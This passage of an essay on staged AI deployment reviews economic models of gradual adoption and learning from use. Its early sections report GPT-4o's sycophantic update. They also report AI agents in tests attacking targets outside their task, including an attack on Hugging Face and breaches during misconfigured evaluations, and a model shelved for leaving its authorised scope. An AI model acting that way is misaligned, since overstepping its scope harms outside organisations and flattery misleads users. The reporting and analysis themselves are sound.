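
*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI released a sycophantic version of its model after testing it. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial's main problem was that it recorded what users liked. People enjoy flattery, so such a trial will tend to count it as an improvement,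 however many people take part.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try updates early. The older version of GPT-4o proved harder to withdraw than the update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. Families have also sued OpenAI over suicides that they link to GPT-4o in general, not just to the April update.

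Anthropic took a more restrictive approach to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and others that maintain important software. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers run beta tests out of self-interest. They note that early audiences often found this idea implausible, and they cite Glasswing as evidence that firms will restrict a release to learn about its risks.

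Much of Anthropic's purpose in the project was to have the participants use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had tools of similar strength. In the terms used earlier, this is a way of shrinking harm. It can work even if the developer learns nothing new about the model, but only if the participants repair their systems before other developers catch up.

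The restriction didn't settle how to handle later models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) gives the company's own assessment that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra from a limited release towards a general one much faster. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later the company gave a limited set of organisations access to the model. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access "over the coming days".

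A few days might reveal a crash or a change in tone like GPT-4o's, but not a slower harm. OpenAI relied more on limiting what the model would do. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through its Daybreak programme, and this slower expansion is the part of the rollout that could protect against misuse.

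The most worrying evidence since then has come from tests. The UK's AI Security Institute studied a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI has also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The evidence behind that decision came from laboratory tests rather than a beta test.

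### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were being tested on their hacking skills, according to METR, an independent testing organisation. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

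Staged market release could not have contained these harms, because they happened during testing. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues described safe deployment as a process in which a developer gradually exposes a model to the outside world as evidence of its safety builds up. Their scheme starts before market release, since they also recommended pausing or delaying training when test results are worrying. They listed the ability to break out of a local environment among the dangerous capabilities to test for. But testing for that ability can cause the harm unless the developer isolates the system well enough, so laboratories need to be as careful when they first test a system internally as when they first release it to customers.

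### How much weight the record can bear

Showing that staging reduces harm requires comparing products released in stages with similar products released all at once. This is rarely possible for AI or driverless cars, because there are few products and each one differs from the last. Medicines allow a closer comparison, since some drugs reach the market faster than others. Zhu and Liu found that drugs with three or more of the FDA's schemes for speeding up development and review had their first serious safety event at about four times the rate of drugs with none. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 10.2, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Drugs with only one scheme had their first safety event of any kind later than drugs with none, so the results don't show that risk simply rises with speed. The fastest drugs also tend to treat the most serious diseases, and they may be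 riskier for reasons unrelated to the time spent on trials.

Counts of known problems also depend on how hard people look. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020, based on indirect signs of benefit. The FDA later took a safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. It did so for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis, and for 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for safety analyses on drugs that already looked risky, but better searching probably explains part of the gap. The study did not compare these drugs with cancer drugs that had ordinary approval, so it can't show whether early approval made safety worse.

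The same problem is worse for AI, where the developer usually chooses which models to stage, what to measure and how much to publish. Anthropic restricted Mythos, while OpenAI sent the GPT-4o update to its users within two days. If a company publishes no problems from a limited release, outsiders can't tell whether there were none, nobody looked, or the company withheld them. Outsiders also helped reveal several of the known problems. An Austin school district reported most of the known school-bus incidents, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its own systems.

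Society could recover from almost all the recorded harms, though the people who suffered them could not always do so. Doctors could stop giving RotaShield, Waymo could change its software again, and OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o. These cases are good evidence that limited or early use can expose ordinary faults in time to correct them, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. If a staged release did prevent a catastrophe, its success would be hard to recognise afterwards, because the record would contain only a small fault and a cancelled launch.

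## If time alone reveals the risk, how slowly should a technology spread?

Past releases show which faults a limited release can catch, but not how many years a dangerous technology should take to spread. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate this by assuming that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their numerical example, the technology should take between 40 and 60 years to reach the whole economy.

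### An old technology, a new one and a possible disaster

The model economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where Q_O and Q_N are the technologies' qualities and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The new technology's quality grows at rate gN, faster than the old one's rate, gO. A hypothetical planner chooses each sector's technology at each moment to maximize total output minus damage, discounting the future at rate ρ.

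The new technology turns out to be harmful with probability µ. If it is harmful, a disaster strikes at a random date with hazard rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage of δQ_N a year, where δ differs between sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on cases where this damage is at least as large as the sector's output, so every affected sector should go back to the old technology. But each has a probability η of being unable to. Their example is schools that cannot get rid of AI chatbots even once it is clear that the chatbots harm learning. Before the disaster, any sector can switch in either direction at no cost.

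Every year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic, because a harmful technology might have struck by now and a harmless one never would. Bayes' rule gives the speed of this change. While nothing happens,

µ falls at the rate λµ(1 − µ).

Over t years without a disaster, the odds µ/(1 − µ) fall to e^(−λt) times their initial value. If a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster (λ = 0.05), µ falls from 30% to 10% after about 27 years without one.

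### When a sector should switch

A sector that adopts the new technology gains αQ_N − Q_O a year but faces a probability of µλη a year that the disaster strikes and traps it. The planner has to compare the gain with the expected loss.

A flow that grows at rate g for ever, discounted at rate ρ, is worth 1/(ρ − g) times its current annual amount. A trapped sector gives up its old output, worth Q_O/(ρ − gO), and suffers damage in excess of its new output, worth (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − gN). Setting the annual gain equal to the expected annual loss gives a threshold, L, for the damage that a sector can risk:

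(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(µλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO).

Here the quality gap q is the natural logarithm of Q_N/Q_O, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. Sectors with δ below L should adopt, and the others should wait. The least harmful sectors go first because they lose less if they are trapped, while all sectors gain the same amount from adopting. This assumes that α and η are the same in every sector.

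For example, let ρ = 0.05, gO = 0.02, α = 1, q = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.5. The old technology then produces 0.82 for every 1 the new one produces, so adopting gains 0.18 a year. If µ is 10%, a sector has a 0.25% chance each year of being trapped. With gN = 0.03, the damage threshold is about 1.90. A sector with damage at this threshold would lose 72 if trapped, made up of 27 in old output and 45 in net damage. Its expected loss is therefore 0.25% of 72, or 0.18 a year, which equals the gain from adopting.

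If the new technology grows at 4% instead of 3%, the threshold drops to 1.45, so fewer sectors should adopt. If µ is 30% and growth is 3%, the threshold is 0.94, and no sector should adopt because every sector's damage is at least 1. If the quality gap stays fixed, the first sector adopts once µ falls below about 27%.

The gap wouldn't stay fixed, because the new technology improves faster than the old one. After the 27 quiet years that bring µ from 30% to 10%, the threshold would be about 3.6 with 3% growth and 2.9 with 4% growth. Both are much higher than with a fixed gap, but the threshold is still lower with faster growth.

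### A slow start, then a rush

Adoption is gradual because the threshold rises as µ falls and the quality gap widens. Adoption also typically speeds up. The expected loss from adopting is proportional to µ, so halving µ roughly doubles the net damage a sector can risk. Halving µ from 10% to 5% lets many more sectors adopt than halving it from 20% to 10%, and takes about as many years.

Whether adoption speeds up over time depends on how the sectors differ. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology would do the same damage in every sector but suits some sectors better than others. The most productive sectors then adopt it first, and learning tends to make adoption slow down over time rather than speed up.

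The published example uses a discount rate of 4% and old-technology growth of 2%. The technologies start with equal quality, and damages are spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output. A disaster would arrive after 20 years on average and trap half of the sectors using the new technology. For the initial probability of a disaster, Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the 10% median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to cover lesser harms too. They report that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. The table shows the path their formula gives as long as no disaster happens.

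| Years without a disaster | Probability that a disaster will come | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts earlier, in about year 9 compared with year 18, because it soon becomes clearly better than the old one. It falls behind after about year 22, when the larger potential damage starts to matter more than the larger gain.

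These dates are only illustrative. The 2% growth rate and the 4% discount rate have some basis in economic data, and the growth advantages come from a forecast of what AI and automation might add. But nobody has measured the damages, the share of sectors that would be trapped or the average delay before a disaster, and the dates are sensitive to all three. If the average delay were 10 years instead of 20, the slower-growing technology would reach every sector in about 32 years instead of 43. If the delay were 40 years, it would take about 51.

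### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more promising technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also gives the distant future a larger share of the technology's total value, so losing a few early years of benefit matters less. As the new technology's growth rate, gN, approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption at any given date falls to zero.

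The first reason depends on the kind of harm. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman test damages that stay constant as the technology improves. Adoption is then much faster, and higher growth speeds it up further. They argue that damage growing in proportion to the technology suits AI better, because a model that writes better text can also write better disinformation. Constant damage may be the better assumption for a technology whose main danger is a toxic by-product. Higher growth also speeds up adoption when damages are smaller than a sector's output, although gradual adoption can still be best.

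The paradox also relies heavily on the assumption that trapped sectors stay trapped for ever while their damage keeps growing. Because the harm is never repaired in the example, each unit of annual net damage counts as 500 units with 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate (1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038)), and as 71 units with 2.6% growth.

Suppose instead that a trapped sector had a 5% chance each year of finding a way back to the old technology. The multipliers would fall to about 19 and 16. With the rest of the published example unchanged, full adoption would take about 15 years for the faster-growing technology and 24 years for the slower one. Adoption would still be gradual, but the paradox that the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly would disappear. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest a similar change to their model, allowing a dangerous technology to become safe as society develops defences.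 So the advice to adopt gradually is more robust than the advice to be slowest with the fastest-growing technology, which applies mainly to harms that grow with the technology and that people can't repair for a very long time.

### Does expecting to know more justify caution now?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, learning leads more sectors to adopt the technology later, but the prospect of learning doesn't keep any sector from adopting it now. The threshold contains today's µ and no future values of it, so a planner who faced the same chance of disaster this year but never expected to learn anything more would choose the same sectors today. This is because sectors can switch without loss before the disaster and adoption doesn't affect what anyone learns. Learning therefore has a narrower role in the formula than Acemoglu and Lensman suggest when they describe gradual adoption as a way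 for society to wait and learn.

In other settings, expecting to learn more does change today's choice, though not always towards caution. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product that may be toxic, whose harm depends on the total amount used over time. Society chooses how much to use now and how much later. Before the second choice, scientists may learn how toxic the product is, and what they learn doesn't depend on how much people have used. They ask whether a society that expects better information should use less now than one that doesn't.

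Better information about the danger has two opposing effects on how much people use a product today. It lets them match their later use to the true danger, which makes them better off on average and so less worried about using the product now. But it also makes the future more variable, because people will use a lot after good news and little after bad news. Someone who saves more when the future becomes less certain will respond by using less today.

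The balance depends on two properties of the utility function v, which describes how much people value different levels of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike risk. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save in response to it. Gollier and colleagues show that expecting better information lowers use today only if

P ≥ 2A.

In the standard case of constant relative risk aversion, with coefficient γ, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption x. The condition P ≥ 2A then reduces to γ ≤ 1. At exactly 1, the prospect of better science makes no difference, and above 1 it is a reason to use more of the product now. This requirement is demanding. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares compared with safe assets would take a value of around 30. Even when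 the condition holds, it isn't always enough to justify caution. It guarantees caution for one family of utility functions (which includes the standard case), for small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, so they may later wish they had used less. In their numerical example, the damage per unit is either 0.8 or 1.15 with equal odds, and a later scientific signal is correct up to 70% of the time. With γ = 0.5, replacing a useless signal with the best one cuts first-period use from 10 to 4 if the stock can be removed. If it can't, use falls below 2. With γ = 1, the signal affects first-period use only if irreversibility matters. With γ = 2, better information increases use if the stock can be removed and has mixed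 effects if it can't.

As in the forest owner's case, expecting to know more in ten years is a much stronger reason to hold back when people can't undo today's choice.

### Why firms move too early, and in the wrong order

The planner counts all the damage, but a private firm counts only the part it bears, which Acemoglu and Lensman call γ (unrelated to the coefficient above), and ignores the external harm. A firm adopts when γ is below the threshold L, so it tends to adopt too soon whenever γ is smaller than δ.

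Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the damage, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 acts as if the damage were 2. In their published example with slower growth, every sector would adopt by about year 31, while the planner would wait until about year 43. With faster growth, every sector would adopt by about year 40, and the planner would wait until about year 59.

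Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, starting in the sectors where they have least to lose instead of those where the technology could do least harm to society, as the planner would. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Total adoption could then look reasonable even though the technology had spread first to the sectors that should have waited longest.

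### What taxes and bans can achieve

A tax on using the new technology can correct both problems if the government can set a different rate for each sector. The right annual tax is the expected harm that the firm ignores:

tax = µλη × (δ − γ)/(ρ − gN) × Q_N.

In the earlier example with µ at 10% and growth at 3%, a sector whose damage is 4 but whose firms count only 2 would face a tax of a quarter of its output. With 4% growth, the tax would be half its output.

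As time passes without a disaster, growing confidence lowers the tax and the technology's growing power raises it, so the tax changes at a rate of gN − λ(1 − µ) a year. In the example with 3% growth, it would be falling by 1.5% a year. It eventually falls to zero only if λ is greater than gN, meaning that people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows. Otherwise, a regulator might have to keep raising the tax through decades of apparent safety, which would be hard to defend politically.

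Acemoglu and Lensman focus on taxes paid before the disaster. A tax on the damage afterwards could give firms the same incentive if they expected to pay it. But firms may doubt that a government would collect it, because by then the trapped firms couldn't respond and the others would already have left.

Governments may not know enough to set a separate tax for every sector. A single rate can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, so it achieves the best outcome only if the sectors that endanger society most are also those whose firms have most to lose. If the two rankings are exactly opposite, the best single tax prevents adoption in every sector until a certain date, when all sectors adopt at once.

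A temporary ban on adoption in the most dangerous sectors can change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it differs from the supervised trials that financial regulators run. Sectors below a chosen damage level may adopt freely, and those above it must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone, provided that firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. Combining the ban with a single tax generally works better than either alone, because the tax can also slow the sectors that remain free to adopt.

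A regulator still needs a rough ranking of sectors by potential harm. Acemoglu and Lensman consider such a ranking realistic, and point to the European Union's proposal to set stricter rules for AI systems intended for high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure. The ranking is easier to produce than the tax rates, but a ban based on it fails if the worst harm comes from a sector that everyone thought was safe.

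### Learning without users

In this model, the disaster arrives at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. Slow adoption therefore reduces the damage but not the probability of disaster. In the published example, the chance that the disaster ever happens is 20% on every path. If all sectors adopted on the first day, an average of 10% of them would end up trapped. On the optimal path with 2.6% growth, the average is about 2%.

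The reduction comes from letting time pass while few sectors are exposed. If the technology is harmful, there is an 88% chance that the disaster will have struck by year 43, when the last sector would have adopted the technology had there been no disaster. The calculation assumes the economy survives the disaster, so it doesn't apply to an event that would end the economy. Separate growth models with a known risk of extinction cover that case. The calculation also doesn't apply to a global catastrophe that a single use could set off.

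Acemoglu and Lensman chose the fixed rate for simplicity, but they argue that it is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before its use is widespread. The evidence could come from laboratory research, experience abroad or the study of similar products. This learning by waiting differs from the problem in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where extra time helps only to the extent that safety research uses it to produce protection.

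In Acemoglu and Lensman's published example with 2.6% growth, no sector uses the new technology for the first 18 years. During those years, the planner's estimate of the risk falls from 20% to 9%, only because a disaster that could have happened without any users hasn't happened. It is hard to believe that planners could learn this way about harms such as disinformation or job losses, which can't appear until somebody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may increase the risk or help people learn about it, and leave both possibilities to future work. If evidence came only from use, the planner would learn nothing in those 18 years, and it might be worth letting a few sectors start much earlier.

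## If only use reveals the risk, should deployment be faster?

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, concludes that when people can discover dangers only through use, society should generally adopt AI faster, so that harms come to light sooner and regulators can react. The argument is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

Gans was responding to calls for delay, including a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. People learn about harms from a pause only if they can study them during it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

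In a January 2024 draft, Gans explains that laboratory tests work when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use, which is roughly true of drugs and building materials, but work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, an AI tool might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but also give them new ways to learn over several years. A short test would detect the first effect and miss the second, so it could delay a technology that does no harm overall.

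### Two periods and one warning

In Gans's model, a planner chooses the share x of possible users who adopt a technology in the first period, and then chooses again in the second. Full use for one period brings a benefit b. With probability µ the technology is harmful, and full use then also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ. Acemoglu and Lensman use the same symbol for something else.

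If a technology is harmful, releasing it to a share x of users produces a warning before the second period with probability x. For example, a release to 30% of users has a 30% chance of exposing a harmful technology. A harmless technology never produces a warning, so if none comes, the probability of harm falls from µ to µ(1 − x) ÷ (1 − µx).

Suppose b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. If the planner could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm, µ, were at most b/d, or 20%.

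Now let the planner learn, and let use be reversible. Full adoption in the first period is worth b − µd on average. It also settles the question, so in the second period the planner keeps a harmless technology and drops a harmful one. The total is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b,

which is positive when

µ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb).

In the example, the limit is 1.9 ÷ 5.9, or 32%. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 25% accepts an expected loss of 0.25 in the first period to get the information, and expects to gain 0.675 in the second.

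In this version, a partial release is never better than both full adoption and no adoption. At 25%, a release to less than a quarter of users is a pure loss, because the planner wouldn't continue even after a clean result. Above a quarter, each extra user adds more in information than in expected damage, so the planner should choose full adoption.

If use is irreversible, the planner can expand in the second period but can't cut back. Provided that a clean first period leads to full adoption, the expected value is

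(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. A warning comes with probability µx, and it saves the remaining 1 − x of users from a net loss of d − b each. Learning is worth nothing at x = 0, when nobody can produce a warning, or at x = 1, when nobody is left to protect. The best partial release is

x = 1/2 + (b − µd) ÷ (2δµ(d − b)),

capped at 1. This gives 73% of users when µ is 15%, and 44% when µ is 22%. At 25% the formula still gives 36%, but the expected value of that release is −0.11, so the planner should never adopt. The switch comes at about 23%, where the best first release drops from 41% of users to none.

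These conditions follow from the assumptions in Gans's draft but differ from the ones printed there. The draft has d − δb in the reversible condition, which would raise the limit from 32% to 46%, but at 40% full adoption would lose 0.46 on average. For irreversible use, the draft omits the comparison between a partial release and not adopting at all, so it allows adoption up to 27%. Its printed formula for the partial release also gives an impossible 103% of users when µ is 15%. Correcting these slips narrows the range in which a worried planner should adopt but doesn't change the direction of the argument.

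### Who speeds up and who slows down

Gans compares this learning by use with learning by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". He calls a planner optimistic if adoption would be worthwhile without any learning, and pessimistic otherwise. The table shows his conclusions alongside first-period adoption in the numerical example, assuming a laboratory detects half of all harmful technologies before the second period.

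| Learning and reversibility | Gans's verdict, compared with no learning | µ = 15% | µ = 22% | µ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By use, reversible | speed up | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By use, irreversible | optimists slow down, pessimists speed up | 73% | 44% | 0% |
| In the lab, reversible | no change | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In the lab, irreversible | optimists slow down, pessimists unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% |

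"Speed up" means that learning raises the return on a little more first-period use. This higher return doesn't always change what the planner does. An optimistic planner with a reversible technology would release it to everyone anyway, and a planner who is pessimistic enough won't adopt it under any kind of learning.

The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption is therefore smaller than it first appears. If use is irreversible, an optimist should hold back whether the evidence comes from use or from a laboratory, and should hold back more if a laboratory can provide it. A pessimist has a reason to start early only if use is the sole source of evidence.

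*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) reaches a similar result in a richer model. Adoption is irreversible and every past adopter keeps producing noisy evidence, so the evidence grows with both time and the number of adopters. Compared with a world without learning, the socially best number of adopters tends to be higher when people are doubtful about the technology and lower when they are confident. Expanding now improves the evidence for later decisions, while holding back lets more people see that evidence before they decide.

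Reducing the damage can partly substitute for learning. Gans suggests spending on social security and education to prepare for lost jobs, and developing tools to counter misinformation. He also proposes building an archive of historical records, with time stamps that nobody can alter, before forgers can falsify them. If such measures cut d from 5 to 3 in the example, adoption would be worthwhile up to a probability of harm of 33%, even if the planner learned nothing. A planner who put the probability at 25% would no longer need a warning to justify adopting. In the laboratory case with irreversible use, the same cut would lead the optimist, who puts it at 15%, to adopt at once instead of waiting.

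### How wide does the first release have to be?

Gans's all-or-nothing result for reversible use comes from the assumption that the chance of a warning equals the share of users. This assumption describes common faults poorly. For example, releasing CrowdStrike's faulty update to a tiny fraction of the machines that received it would have revealed the fault.

An alternative assumption is that a release to a share x of users exposes a harmful technology with probability 1 − e^(−100x). A 1% release then has a 63% chance of exposing it, and a 5% release has a 99% chance. Under this assumption, the best first release for the planner at 25% with reversible use is about 6% of users, worth 0.66, compared with 0.43 for releasing to everyone. If use is irreversible, the best first release is about 4%, worth 0.61, whereas the planner in the original model would not adopt the technology at all.

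The need to learn from use is a reason to deploy early, but it is a reason to deploy widely only if a small group of users can't produce the evidence. Gans (2024) gives similar advice to a general audience in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, where he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. In his academic draft, he treats the beta tests in Guerreiro and colleagues' model as closer to lab learning, because they can produce a signal with almost no adoption.

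Some of the harms he mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, may appear only once a technology is widely used. A warning of those harms may require a large x, and for them the original assumption is closer to the truth.

Wide use also has to produce its warning in time. In the earlier example of full release with a 25% chance of harm, if the warning sometimes comes too late for the second decision, release is worthwhile only if a harmful technology has at least a 53% chance of revealing its harm within the first period. Otherwise, fast adoption exposes more people without teaching the planner enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that appear only after both enough use and enough time, and for new information that changes the meaning of earlier results.

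### When the warning is the disaster

Gans writes mainly about harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He mentions catastrophic risks but doesn't build his model around them. Applying the model to a catastrophe requires changing its assumption that a warning does no harm beyond the ordinary damage of the period in which it arrives.

Let the warning itself be a disaster with a one-off loss K. The planner can stop using the technology afterwards but can't recover K. With reversible use and the original warning rule, full adoption now pays only if

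µ ≤ (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + K + δb).

At a 25% probability of harm, full adoption was worth 0.425 before the new loss, which subtracts 0.25K on average. Full adoption is therefore no longer worthwhile if K exceeds 1.7. A loss of that size is fairly modest, since a harmless technology would bring benefits of 1.9 over the two periods. The threshold is lower still if use is irreversible. At a 22% probability of harm, a K of about 0.3 is enough to rule out adoption, compared with 2.7 if use is reversible.

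The table shows the highest probability of harm at which full adoption is worthwhile. The last column is for a planner who would keep using the technology even after the disaster, and so gains nothing from the warning.

| One-off loss K | Stops after the disaster | Carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 20% |
| 1.7 | 25% | 17% |
| 10 | 12% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

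As K grows, the two columns converge. If the technology is harmful, stopping saves δ(d − b), or 3.6, however large the disaster was. Gans's reason for deploying faster is the value of learning whether to stop, and that value is trivial next to a disaster of 1,000. Deployment is then an ordinary gamble on whether the technology is harmful.

The planner would be bolder if the technology lasted longer than two periods. If a harmless technology produced benefits forever, the K that reverses the conclusion at 25% would rise from 1.7 to 26. But a catastrophe may also destroy future benefits from everything else, so K itself would grow with the horizon too.

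A smaller first release doesn't help much either if a few users are enough to set off the disaster. It avoids most of the ordinary damage, but the disaster is almost as likely as with a full release. With the steeper warning curve from the 6% release, the planner at 25% can accept a K of about 2.6 instead of 1.7.

Near misses change the result far more. If one first warning in 100 is the disaster itself and the other 99 are harmless alarms that the planner acts on, the planner at 25% can accept a K of up to 170. The argument for learning by use therefore depends on whether a less harmful warning usually comes before a disaster and whether people stop deployment in response.

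A laboratory test provides evidence without incurring the loss K, but it has to be good. If K is zero, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 25% would value a test that catches 72% of harmful technologies as much as releasing to everyone. If K is 100, the test would have to catch 97% to make release worthwhile after a clean result. According to Economic Policy's summary, people who can't learn during a pause have no option but to push forward unless they are really worried. With K at 100, anyone who puts the probability of harm above about 2% is worried enough, and shouldn't release at all if no test is good enough.

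### When everyone waits for somebody else

Gans's planner decides for the whole of society, but in a market each person or firm decides separately and would like the others to go first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey, explains that those who act early give useful information to everyone else, so people can delay too much. Gans notes a similar problem among countries, since each can learn from what happens elsewhere and so may do too little of the learning itself.

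Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, model how slow the result can be. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about a new product, such as a type of elective surgery. Adopting it is irreversible and brings a gain of 1 if the product is good and a loss of 1 if it is bad. People get chances to adopt at random times. If the product is bad, new adopters' experiences sometimes become public and prove that it is bad. Nobody would adopt after such news, so the analysis concerns only the period before it.

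Someone who waits a little longer gives up some of the expected gain, 1 − 2µ, because it arrives later. In return they may hear bad news in time. When some people adopt and others wait, the two must balance. With a discount rate r and no outside source of news,

r(1 − 2µ) = µB,

where B is the annual rate at which a bad product would be exposed. If r is 5% and µ is 20%, B is 15% a year, so a bad product would stay hidden for almost seven years on average if the rate didn't change. The rate rises as people grow more confident and more of them adopt.

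B depends only on patience and beliefs. If a website made each user's bad experience twice as likely to become public, half as many people would adopt at any given belief, so the evidence would arrive no faster. While this waiting game lasts, with r at 5%, the probability of harm takes about nine years without bad news to fall from 30% to 10%.

In Frick and Ishii's model, once people are waiting for one another, better channels for sharing experience slow adoption and leave the average person no better off. They call this a saturation effect. People learn at the same speed at first, then more slowly for a time, and later faster. A planner in the model would start adoption earlier and have everyone adopt as soon as they could.

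The effect occurs only if waiting could bring bad news. Good news wouldn't change the mind of someone already willing to adopt the technology, so they gain nothing by waiting for it. Dangerous technologies fit this condition well, because a disaster is much more likely to make headlines than a year without one.

Some evidence from real markets suggests that people experiment less when they can learn from others. Frick and Ishii cite a study in Mozambique, which found that farmers with many adopters of a new crop in their network may be less likely to adopt it early. Another study found that Indian rice growers, who can learn less from their neighbours because their plots vary more, were more likely to experiment than wheat growers. Both studies concern crops, where the farmer who experiments bears most of the loss.

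Waiting can also produce an S-shaped adoption curve, with a slow start followed by rapid growth, which looks much like staged deployment even though nobody planned it. The slow start shows only that most people are holding back, and the early adopters may be too few to reveal a rare harm.

People have less reason to wait when other people's experience doesn't apply to them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that has to learn how AI works in its own organisation. The firm can't learn this by waiting, so it may run a pilot even if its rivals have run theirs. Firms therefore have a reason to find out whether a system suits their own staff and data, but much less reason to look for dangers that every user shares, because they can still rely on other firms to find those.

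Laiho and colleagues also find that people who decide separately adopt later and less than a planner would choose, especially when learning could be fast. But the planner wouldn't always have everyone adopt at once. Past adopters keep producing evidence, so holding some people back lets them decide with better information. Staging can therefore be the best policy even when users bear all the harm.

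External harm has the opposite effect on adoption. In Frick and Ishii's model, adopters bear the whole loss from a bad product. If they bore only a quarter of it and other people bore the rest, they would gain less from waiting. At a 20% probability of harm, B would then have to be 75% a year instead of 15% to reach the balance, so adoption would have to run five times as fast before anyone chose to wait. If adopters bore none of the loss, nobody would wait.

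Whether a market moves too slowly or too fast depends on which of these effects is larger. Patients choosing a new operation bear most of its risks, so they may well wait too long. A firm that adopts a technology capable of causing a catastrophe bears only a small part of the damage, so it is more like the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that adopt too quickly. For catastrophic risks, the harm to others is likely to outweigh the temptation to wait.

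## Will a developer run the right beta test, and what rule would correct it?

A developer that bears only a small part of the harm from its product has little reason to test it carefully. Guerreiro and colleagues calculate how large a beta test such a developer would run, how large a test would be best for society, and which rules could make the two sizes match. In their model, a limit on the number of testers works, but Pigouvian taxes generally fail. These taxes, economists' usual remedy for external harm, make a firm pay for the damage it does to other people.

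### How many people should test it?

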